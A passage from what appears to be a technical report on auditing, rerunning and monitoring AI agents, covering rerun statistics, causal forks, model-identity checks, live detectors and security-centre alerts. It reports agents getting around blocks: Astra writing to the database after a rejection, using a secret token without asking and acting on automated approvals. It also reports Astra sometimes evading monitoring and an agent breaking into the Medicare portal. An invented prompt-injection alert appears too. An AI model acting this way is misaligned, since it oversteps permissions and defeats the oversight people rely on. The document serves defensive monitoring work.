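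Hidden reasoning, such as the encrypted part of Codex's, limits forks in particular. Playback still works, because the harness acts on the model's messages and tool calls. But an engineer can't edit the reasoning at step 12 to see whether the agent would have acted differently. If a re-execution makes the same tool call, the engineer also can't check whether it did so for the same reason.

An operator using an open-weight model can keep the model's files and so avoid silent changes to the model. The operator also needs to keep the engine version, the settings and access to the same type of GPU. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a calculation that repeats exactly on one system may give a different result with other hardware or software.

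## Testing behaviour that varies from run to run

Suppose the operator changes the email agent's harness so that the agent should ask Omar for help after a block instead of rewording the email. An engineer reruns the task once, and the agent asks Omar. The change may have worked, but the engineer would usually see the same result if it had done nothing and the agent reworded only one blocked email in fifty. A useful test therefore repeats the task many times and reports how often the agent rewords the email, with a margin of uncertainty.

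An investigator may want to know several things about the reworded email, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did this run break a rule? | The record of the run | Yes, no or undecidable |
| How often would the agent do this? | Many independent re-executions | A rate with an interval |
| Did a particular input cause it? | Many forks with and without that input | A difference between two rates, with an interval |

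### How many reruns are enough

If a fault occurs with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 2% fault, this reaches 95% at 149 runs. The same formula shows what an engineer can conclude from a series of clean runs. The 95% upper bound is the fault rate at which n clean runs in a row would have had only a 5% chance:

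(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Clean runs | Chance of missing a 2% fault | 95% upper bound on the fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 59 | 30% | 5% |
| 149 | 5% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1% |

After 300 clean runs, the true fault rate may be zero, but it could also be close to 1%. For an agent that handles 5,000 blocked emails a month, a 1% rate would mean about 50 reworded ones. If the fault appears in 6 of the 300 runs, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The engineer should choose the number of runs beforehand and count all of them. Someone who keeps going until they get 149 clean runs in a row will eventually get them, even if the fault appears in 2% of runs.

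### How much repeated runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on 500 software-repair tasks. It tested every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings on the full set ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

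The runs diverged early. With one model and harness, they first differed at a median of the 5th token at normal temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. The model then wrote that it would "search for the Paginator class" in one run and "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

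Such variation can hide or imitate an improvement. If the score varies between passes with standard deviation σ, and an engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

passes. With the median σ of 1.5 points, that is 9 passes for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. Since each pass covers 500 tasks, the one-point comparison takes 18,000 runs per agent. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, estimated that comparisons based on single runs put models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time. His agents took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, on average, in ten attempts at the same question.

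For agents that call tools, it helps to measure separately whether they choose the same tools and whether they fill in the same details. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. He compared every pair of runs in two ways:

- Tool sequence similarity is one minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tools into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. If one run queries, scans and sends while another only queries and sends, the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.
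- Argument consistency is the share of all distinct details that both runs have in common at the same step. Two emails with the same recipient and different texts share one detail of three, or 0.33.

Consistency averaged 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments, and argument consistency fell to 0.52 when requests were ambiguous. Task-and-model combinations with more consistent tool sequences succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency did not predict success, so Yagubyan calls differences in arguments benign, but whether they are benign depends on what counts as success. In the email example, text A contained an account number and text B did not, and that difference is entirely in an argument.

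He also suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run, because 60% of first differences occurred there. But his tasks were short, and even the hard ones averaged three calls, so there were few later calls where runs could first differ. The models he tested are also older, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that an agent can fail in the same way every time, so consistent behaviour is not necessarily correct. In Mehta's experiment, accuracy was only 82–87% even on questions that produced at most two paths.

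### When the arithmetic misleads

The formulas for rerun counts assume independent runs under the conditions the operator cares about. Large differences in difficulty between tasks can break this assumption. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If it had the same chance of solving every task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times, because it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

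For the same reason, 300 reruns of customer 4471's refund show little about other customers. Survey statisticians use a correction for grouped data that gives a rough idea of the loss. With m runs per case and a correlation ρ between runs of the same case, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten runs on each of 30 customers, with a correlation of 0.5, would count as about 55 runs, and the upper bound after no faults would be about 5% instead of 1%. An operator that wants to know about its customers in general should test more customers rather than rerun the same ones. In the extreme case, a deterministic server with a fixed seed and fixed tool results would produce one run 300 times over.

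Outside services can change between runs. If a misleading web page has since been corrected, clean reruns don't show how the agent behaved when it read the old version. Rerunning the agent on stored search results solves this, although the measured rate then applies only to those results. The model may change too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes fairness tests of four hosted models, three of which the researchers could not later retest under the same name or through the same access path. When a comparison takes several days, running its conditions in random order, which Hagar's TRACE allows, reduces the risk that an unannounced model update affects one condition more than the other.

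The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test. Customers called "Test User 1" or a mail server that never delivers anything could reveal the test. More reruns would then produce a narrower interval around the wrong rate. Test data that resembles real data makes recognition less likely, and the operator can compare the measured rate with faults found in live use.

### Testing whether an input caused the behaviour

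Suppose the email agent had retrieved an old template with a line for the account number before it wrote text A. The engineer suspects the template. To test this, she forks the run just before the drafting step many times. Half the forks keep the template, and the other half have a harmless document of similar length in its place. The results might be (invented for illustration):

| | Forks | Emails with an account number | Rate |
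|---|---|---|---|
| With the template | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Without it | 200 | 8 | 4% |

The difference is 11 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) ≈ 0.029

so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 17 points, and the template raises the risk. One fork of each kind would probably have shown nothing. At these rates, about 82% of such pairs end the same way, usually with two clean emails. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses single pairs of this kind to train coding agents, also warns that one pair does not establish what an action caused.

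The engineer still can't be certain that the template caused the leak in the original email, since the agent sometimes includes the number without it. If the template never prevents a leak, then 11 of every 15 leaks that occur with it, or 73%, would not have happened without it. Smaller effects take far more forks to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between leak rates of 15% and 4% requires about 110 forks per group, while detecting a difference between 2% and 1% requires about 2,300.

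Both groups have to go through the same forking procedure, because restarting the agent may itself change the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests whether a different action would have repaired a failed run, uses a placebo: it repeats the agent's original action at the same step and lets the agent continue afresh. It then subtracts the success rate of these continuations from the rate with the new action. Its five continuations per action can be enough when researchers average over many failures, but five continuations of a single run without a failure still leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

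Hagar's experiment with remembered sentences, which found that naming a publisher changed the agents' citations, is a full-scale example of such a test. He made 3,000 runs and paired each run that had a memory with one that had none, keeping the model, question and order of search results the same. One memory, which described the user as distrusting the mainstream media and working on a theory about the election's integrity, raised the share of answers citing an article with a false or conspiratorial claim by an average of 6.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 10.0). The effect varied widely between models, so the result of a causal test applies only to the model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such an article in 54% of answers with the memory and 24% without, while the three OpenAI models never cited one.

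An engineer who only needs to know whether an input changes the agent's next decision can avoid most of the computation by resampling that decision instead of rerunning the whole task. ContextEvo, a system in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), edits the context, keeps everything else before the decision fixed, and compares samples of the decision from the original and edited versions.

The choice of fork point also affects what the test measures. Suppose the agent read the template at step 3, saved a draft based on it at step 4 and wrote the email at step 6. If the engineer forks at step 6 and removes the template from the context, the draft remains on disk and the agent may open it. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), this test estimates only the direct effect of what the agent is shown. To measure the total effect, the engineer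 must fork before step 3 or remove both the template and the draft. The paper also recommends measuring how well a fork restores the original state and comparing the result with a threshold set in advance.

Removing one input at a time can miss causes that overlap. If two documents both contain the account number, the agent may still leak it when either one is removed, so each document will appear harmless. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility among steps that interact. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, its validation so far covers only two synthetic models.

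Ordinary logs can't always replace these experiments, however many runs they cover. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if an agent retrieves the same number of memories in every run, the outcomes do not determine how much each memory contributes. Suppose success equals a baseline plus a value for each of five retrieved memories. Raising every memory's value by 1 and lowering the baseline by 5 leaves the predicted results unchanged. An operator could avoid this problem by sometimes withholding a memory at random.

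Another approach is to have a model read the trace and name the source of an action, as in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026). The paper does not claim that this identifies what caused the acting model's computation, but the answers can suggest which input to test first.

### Checking that an output came from the declared model

A measured rate also depends on which model produced the runs. Companies that host open-weight models can save money by serving a smaller or compressed version under the same name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. A verifier can't detect this by rerunning the declared model and requiring identical text, because rounding differences can change the output even when the model is the same.

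Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the logged tokens one by one. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same weights, settings and seed can recalculate the totals. The verifier feeds the whole logged text through the model at once, which is faster than generating it, and calculates for each position

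gap = highest total − total of the logged token

If the verifier's totals are 21.40 for "Queens" and 21.37 for "New", a log containing "New" has a gap of 0.03, which rounding could explain. A gap of 4 would be hard to explain by rounding. The verifier averages the gaps and compares the average with gaps from servers known to be honest.

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest servers and the verifier. The method detected models compressed to 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Compressing only the stored calculations to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest servers used different types of GPU, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one of the three models.

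An operator that wants to run this check later has to log the exact tokens, the seed and the sampling settings. If the provider doesn't support seeds, a customer can send test requests at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise to reproduce. Karvonen and colleagues note that a dishonest provider could then use the right model only for those requests.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates on the way to its output. Once every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. Each set takes 258 bytes to store. A verifier then recalculates the values and counts large mismatches. With the same model on different hardware and software, at most 28 of the 128 values mismatched. When the researchers secretly added instructions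 to the prompt, at least 67 did. With a cut-off of 38 mismatches, the tests produced no false alarms or misses.

Those tests covered fairly large changes. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and light retraining to be harder to detect, and 8-bit calculations came close to the cut-off. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold failed on minor deviations such as compression, while their own activation method detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. They also point out that, with any activation fingerprint, a provider can write whatever text it likes, run it through the declared model and save a matching fingerprint. The fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. The token check protects better against this, because invented text would rarely match the token choices the seed dictates.

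Methods published in 2026 add protection against providers that change their evidence afterwards. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to a summary of the model's internal features before the verifier chooses which parts to inspect. This added at most 2.1% to the work in one configuration and 224 bytes per request. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs of randomly chosen parts of the calculation, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The proofs tie the output to particular weights, but someone still has to confirm that those weights belong to the model named in the contract.

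Customers of closed models have fewer options, since both DiFR and TOPLOC require the weights. Some newer methods need only the service's output. *One Token Is Enough* builds a fingerprint from a model's one-token answers to trivial prompts, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) checks the reasoning summaries the service returns for signs of a substituted model. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), statistical tests can't confirm a closed model's identity without reference weights, but a customer can detect changes by comparing the service's current output with earlier samples. The operator therefore needs to collect answers to a fixed set of prompts while the agent is in service, because it may not be able to obtain them after a complaint.

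## Detecting misbehaviour while the agent runs

Replays and reruns can explain the email agent's mistake, but by then the customer has the email. Live monitoring checks a run while it is in progress or soon after it ends. Its value depends on what a warning can still change:

- Block: software between the model and its tools checks each call before the harness carries it out. The email never leaves.
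- Interrupt: a monitor reads each step as it finishes, and someone stops the run if necessary. The first email has gone, but the agent can't send any more.
- Alert afterwards: the run is over. A person can warn the customer and fix the rule.

In the gym case, the assistant could not undo the deletion, so only a block would have kept the other customer's place on the waiting list. But a blocking check delays every call, and it has less of the trace to examine than a later check because it runs before the tool returns a result. Operators can therefore reserve blocks for actions that are hard to reverse, such as emails and payments, and use slower, later checks for the rest.

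### Rules, baselines and second models

| Detector | Example for the email agent | What it needs recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on one call | Hold any email that contains an account number | Agent, user, tool and full arguments |
| Rule over a sequence | Hold any email that follows a blocked one | Earlier calls in order, with each decision and the source of the data |
| Behavioural baseline | Flag an email to a type of address the agent has never used | Many past runs of the same agent, with its model and permissions at the time |
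| Second model | Judge whether the text could identify the customer | The task, tool calls and results, and the reasoning trace if available |

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found no explicit trail of security events in 40% of the harness projects it examined.

A list of permitted tools is the simplest fixed rule, but it doesn't restrict how the agent uses them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a service run. An agent permitted to use this tool can shut the service down by setting the number to zero. The design therefore sends the rule checker the arguments of each tool call, along with the agent, the user, the tool and details of the session. Such checks are fast and always give the same answer for the same input. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke,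 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds per check.

A rule can also be specific to the task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) builds a plan once per task, using only the trusted objective and the list of tools. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan. For Dana's refund question, the plan would cover customer 4471, so a query about customer 4472 would not match it, even though the agent is allowed to use the database.

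Some violations can be detected only by checking several calls together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes one from a simulation. A user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. The normal route rejected the request, so Astra created the memberships directly in the database. A rule that checks one call at a time might allow the database command, but a sequence rule could flag a rejected request followed by another route to the same result. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews systems that check the order of calls or track a value from one call to the next. These systems can apply such rules only to calls that the monitor observes.

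Missing log fields cause more trouble in live monitoring than in an audit. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from calling an outside service after reading sensitive data unless it has first removed the sensitive parts. If the log doesn't record what kind of data the agent read, an auditor can record the rule as undecidable, but a live monitor still has to allow the call, block it or hold it for a human.

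Security teams already use behavioural baselines, which need no such rules, to monitor employees. Software learns which systems a person uses, when and how much, and flags departures from that pattern. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security executive at Exabeam, which sells this kind of software, explains why these baselines suit agents poorly. An agent may have good reason to work at 3 am, contact dozens of services within seconds and handle volumes of data that would be alarming for an employee. Its permissions may also grow as the operator gives it more to do. If it works through Dana's account, its activity will distort her baseline too.

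The executive recommends a separate baseline for each agent, but Mehta's repeated runs showed that an agent's sequence of actions varies even when nothing is wrong. An unfamiliar sequence is therefore weak evidence of misbehaviour, and a new model version can abruptly change the agent's usual behaviour. Agent-Sentry, a system covered in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combines a baseline from past runs with a fixed rule for sensitive values and a model that reviews ambiguous cases. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of successful prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in material the agent reads, but also 4.9% of harmless runs.

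A second model can attempt judgements that rules can't make, such as whether an email identifies a customer without naming them. It costs more to run, and its answers can vary or be wrong. OpenAI runs such a monitor on all of Astra's tool-using work, including customers' use, which it says takes significant compute. Inside the company, the monitor alerts staff who can stop the work. It grades behaviour from 0 to 4. In a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks, it graded Astra's behaviour 3 or higher in 34 (0.063%). In one of these, Astra took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking the user. Another 13.6% of tasks received a 1 or 2, so an alert for every grade above 0 would have sent reviewers about 7,400 cases.

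### Aegis and the base rate

Aegis, the filter from the *Auditable Agents* research group, is a blocking detector. It searches the text of each tool call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the operator's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human to decide. Nian and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on six of 500 benign calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds, so users would hardly notice the delay.

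The accuracy figures are less certain. If the 48 attacks were a random sample of all attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. But they were a curated set, so the rate may exceed 6% for attacks that someone else devises. The benign calls were database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing, so a company whose legitimate emails often contain account numbers might see more false alarms. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from their own tool and a small test.

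Even if the rates hold, most alerts will be false when harmful calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, ten of them harmful, and the detector catches all ten. It also flags 1.2% of the other 99,990, or about 1,200. In general, if b is the share of calls that are harmful, d the share of those the detector catches and f the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

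Here, the share of alerts that flag harmful calls is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.012), or about 0.8%. At two minutes per alert, reviewers would spend about 40 hours a day to find ten harmful calls.

| False positive rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1,200 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 91% |

A test with 500 calls can't distinguish between the lower rows. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 harmless calls with no false alarms. Six false alarms in 500 calls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%.

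False alarms also accumulate within a run. If each call independently has a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run of 50 calls has a 45% chance of at least one. An operator that blocks every flagged call would disrupt nearly half of such runs. If it holds flagged calls for approval instead, the agents wait and people have to make 1,200 unnecessary decisions a day.

The problem is worst for the rarest and most serious behaviour. OpenAI reserves grade 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. So far, its monitor has given this grade only in error or in synthetic tests.

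An operator can raise the share of alerts that are real by concentrating monitoring where the risk is highest. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more monitoring than one summarising meetings. Suppose all ten harmful calls are among the 5,000 a day that send data outside the company. If Aegis checked only those 5,000, it would raise about 60 false alerts, and 14% of alerts would be real. But the operator would miss unexpected harm in the calls Aegis didn't check, and Srikumar and Nguyen's main argument for monitoring is that it can catch failures nobody predicted.

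### A cheap check first

Staged checking applies a cheap check to every call and an expensive one only to the calls that the first flags. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ and the first flags a share s of all calls, then

average cost = c₁ + s × c₂

detection rate = d₁ × d₂

where d₁ is the share of harmful calls the first check flags and d₂ the share of those that the second confirms. In the example, a second model would read only the 1,210 flagged calls. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and confirmed nine of the ten harmful calls, reviewers would receive 21 alerts, of which nine were real.

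If a second check sees only the calls that the first one flags, it can't catch a harmful call that the first one missed, so the first should flag generously. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a fast text filter caught about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. If only flagged prompts reached a second check, detection could not exceed about 26%. *Governed MCP* instead rejects what the filter catches and sends everything else to a model-based check, which is safer but avoids few model checks when most traffic is harmless.

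Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-known example of the savings. They check conversations for attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic puts the figure for the next version at about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs and gives only the relative amounts of computation they need, but these support Anthropic's figure. The last column multiplies the relative amounts by 23.7%, assuming the older system needed the same extra computation in both papers.

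| System | Cost relative to the older system | Approximate addition to the model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 36% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged cases | 27.8% | 6.6% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for flagged cases | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Staging was only one reason the computation required fell to 1%. Newer models and software also helped. In the third design, the small classifier still processed all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computation. The final design replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already calculated. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less often than in the older system, at a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019.

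An operator that rents a closed model can't see its internal numbers, so it can't add such a probe itself. These classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content in a conversation, whereas an agent monitor may have to judge whether an ordinary database command goes beyond an instruction given forty steps earlier. The final system refused 0.05% of production traffic. A detector that wrongly flagged the same share of tool calls would still raise 50 false alerts a day in the example, or five for every real one.

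### Reasoning traces as evidence

A reasoning trace can show what the agent knew when it acted. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated cybersecurity challenges, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A monitor without access to the reasoning might wrongly treat the action as approved, because it followed a request and a reply.

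OpenAI compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious without reading the reasoning. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because a poor result can look the same whether it was deliberate or the model couldn't do better.

Operators often can't obtain the full reasoning trace. With Codex, they receive a summary and an encrypted block. Outside evaluators may also lack access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing, but it couldn't read the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare how often Astra mentioned being tested with the rate for an older model, GPT-5.5. A company that runs an open-weight model can keep everything the model writes, while customers of closed models mostly depend on the provider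 to monitor the full reasoning.

Agents' written reasoning may also be becoming a weaker signal of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. It was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote. Astra could also do more without written reasoning, in which case a monitor can check only its actions. It sometimes evaded monitoring in adversarial tests where OpenAI instructed or encouraged it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, and judged it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions. But if the trend continues in later models, the company expects to have significantly less confidence in its current monitoring.

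OpenAI does not yet know why control over the reasoning increased, but it is fairly sure that Astra's architecture is not the cause. The architecture still worries some safety experts. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat internal calculations before the model writes anything. Critics fear that other companies will extend this design until models' reasoning is unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry-wide standard on how monitorable a model's reasoning must remain.

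Incriminating reasoning is a good reason to investigate a run, but a run should not be cleared just because its reasoning looks innocent. A live monitor also needs the tool calls and their results, which the harness can record whether or not the model explains its actions.

### The Medicare portal

A case from Australia shows how long detection can take when nobody checks the records promptly. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending as part of a test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

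| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, the agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email |

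The agent's access went undetected for up to 54 days, and OpenAI took at least another 29 days to report it. OpenAI attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. OpenAI also reportedly took a week to notice its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in July (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

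OpenAI apparently had adequate records of the Medicare run, since its staff found the access by reviewing billions of past runs. But by August it was too late to block or interrupt the agent. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met blocks that told it "no" and had found a way around them. A sequence rule that looked for repeated refusals followed by success through another route might have flagged the run in June. It would also have raised false alarms, because an agent researching the web meets many refusals and often has a legitimate alternative.

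The government's own systems missed the intrusion too, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Services Australia could have seen the requests reaching its server, but not the agent's task, reasoning or earlier attempts at the health institute. When OpenAI did get in touch, it emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs, where the message waited almost 36 hours until the security team's daily check.

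## What security analysts need to see

When an alert about an agent reaches a security operations centre (SOC), an analyst has minutes to decide whether it is real, how much is affected and what to stop. The full record of the run is little help unless the analyst can find the few relevant lines.

### How a SOC works

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a SOC's core work as threat detection, alert triage and incident response. When detection software raises an alert, an analyst triages it by deciding whether it is false or deserves investigation. If it does, the team works out what happened and responds, for example by blocking an account. Analysts usually do this in a SIEM, the system that collects logs and alerts from across the organisation. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*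 (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a typical SOC as having two to ten staff and running around the clock, with playbooks that set out how to handle each kind of alarm and whom to contact.

Triage is much faster than investigation. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined the records of the SOC at NCSA, a US supercomputing centre. The team detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average. An investigator with weeks to spare can read an agent's trace, but a triage analyst doesn't have time. A context of 100,000 tokens holds roughly 75,000 words, which take about five hours to read, and a long run contains many contexts.

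Prose is also hard to search in a SIEM, because SIEM rules mostly compare fields with values. A rule can find every email to an outside address, but it can't reliably find the paragraph in which a model justified working around a block. A trace designed for debugging may also omit the agent's owner, its other permissions, or a way to stop it. *What to Log for AI Agent Activity* (Ben Naim, 2026), a security vendor's guide, describes teams that collect every available log three days after an incident and discover hours later that nobody recorded which prompt led to the tool call.

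### An alert for an agent incident

Suppose a customer's message to the email agent has an attachment with hidden instructions. A useful alert might look like this (details invented for illustration):

```
ALERT 2207   10:46                              run still active
Summary           Agent sent a file to an outside address after a
                  block on its first attempt
Agent             email agent 2.1.0, run r-204
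                  owner: Priya (support systems)
Delegated by      Dana (support)
                  task: answer customer 4471 about a late refund
Triggering input  attachment from customer 4471, asks for
                  "all open refunds"                        [step 3]
Actions           10:41  read 212 customer records          [step 4]
                  10:42  email to refunds@example.net:
                         blocked, account numbers found     [step 5]
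                  10:43  email to same address, zip file:
                         accepted by mail server            [step 7]
Permissions       database: read all customers (agent's account)
                  email: send as Dana (Dana's account)
                  payments: none
Can be undone     2 emails in the queue: yes    sent email: no
Confidence        a file left the company: high
                  it held customer data: medium
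                  the attachment led to this: medium
Not recorded      contents of the zip file
                  approvals, 10:30 to 10:50 (approval log offline)
To suspend        1  stop run r-204
                  2  withdraw the agent's database and email access
                  3  stop all 14 running copies
Full trace        r-204, opens at step 3
```

Each field supports a decision that the analyst has to make:

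| Field | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| Agent and owner | Whom to call, and which other runs to check |
| Delegator and task | Whether the actions fit the request |
| Triggering input | Whether to treat this as an attack, and what to search for in other runs |
| Actions and targets | How far the damage reaches and whom to warn |
| Permissions | How urgent it is to stop the agent |
| Can be undone | What to do first |
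| Confidence | Whether to act now or check first |
| Not recorded | Which conclusions to hold back |
| Ways to suspend | How much to stop |
| Link to the trace | Where the investigator should start reading |

The database query is suspicious because of the agent's task. Answering a question about one late refund doesn't require reading 212 records, though preparing a monthly refund report might. The agent's permissions show what it could do next. It can't make payments, so the analyst can contact the payments team later, but it can still read every customer's record.

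Each claim needs its own confidence rating. A single score of 70%, for example, would hide that the mail server confirmed the email was sent, while the link to the attachment is only inferred. The note about the approval log also keeps the analyst from mistaking a missing record for a missing approval.

The three ways to suspend the agent have different drawbacks. If the analyst stops one run, the other copies can still open the same attachment. Stopping all fourteen interrupts replies to other customers. With any of the three, the mail server may still send the two queued emails, so the analyst should hold those first.

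Following some privacy advice would leave this alert without much of the detail an analyst needs. To keep personal data out of logs, Ben Naim recommends recording the type of each argument in a tool call but not its value. An analyst would then know that the agent had emailed an address, but not which one, and couldn't ask the recipient to delete the file. His data access records are more useful here because they include the resource and the number of rows and bytes. The 212 rows would stand out. If the operator stores the sensitive values separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends for message content, the alert can use them.

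### From the agent's record to the SIEM

Analysts already use many separate tools. Hahn and Mamoon (2026) describe analysts deciding whether alerts are real under strict time limits, using data spread over several platforms. These analysts also distrust new tools that may disrupt their work without saving time. Agent alerts should therefore arrive in the SIEM the team already uses, which takes some preparation.

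The first step is to normalise the records by translating each product's field names and values into the SIEM's own. The security schema OCSF can help, but Soto's *Observability Challenges in Multi Agentic Environments*, written for the SIEM maker Splunk, found no widely adopted schema that covers an agent's steps for security purposes. Soto ran two sets of agents, one for customer service and one for testing detection rules, and sorted their fields into four groups: identity, workflow state, data in transit and data at rest. These groups cover most of the alert above, but an operator would have to add the owner and what can be undone.

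The SIEM then joins the agent's record with logs from other systems. Around the second email, it might find these lines (again invented):

```
identity      09:02:40   user dana       token issued to app "email agent"
endpoint      10:42:51   host agent-07   zip program wrote refunds.zip
network       10:43:07   host agent-07   4.1 MB to mail server
agent trace   10:43:08   run r-204       send_email, 1 attachment: success
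mail server   10:43:08   user dana       message to refunds@example.net
```

The endpoint log, which comes from the computer where the agent ran, shows which file was involved. The network log shows the amount of data, which is far more than one customer's refund history would need. Neither log depends on the agent's software reporting its own actions correctly.

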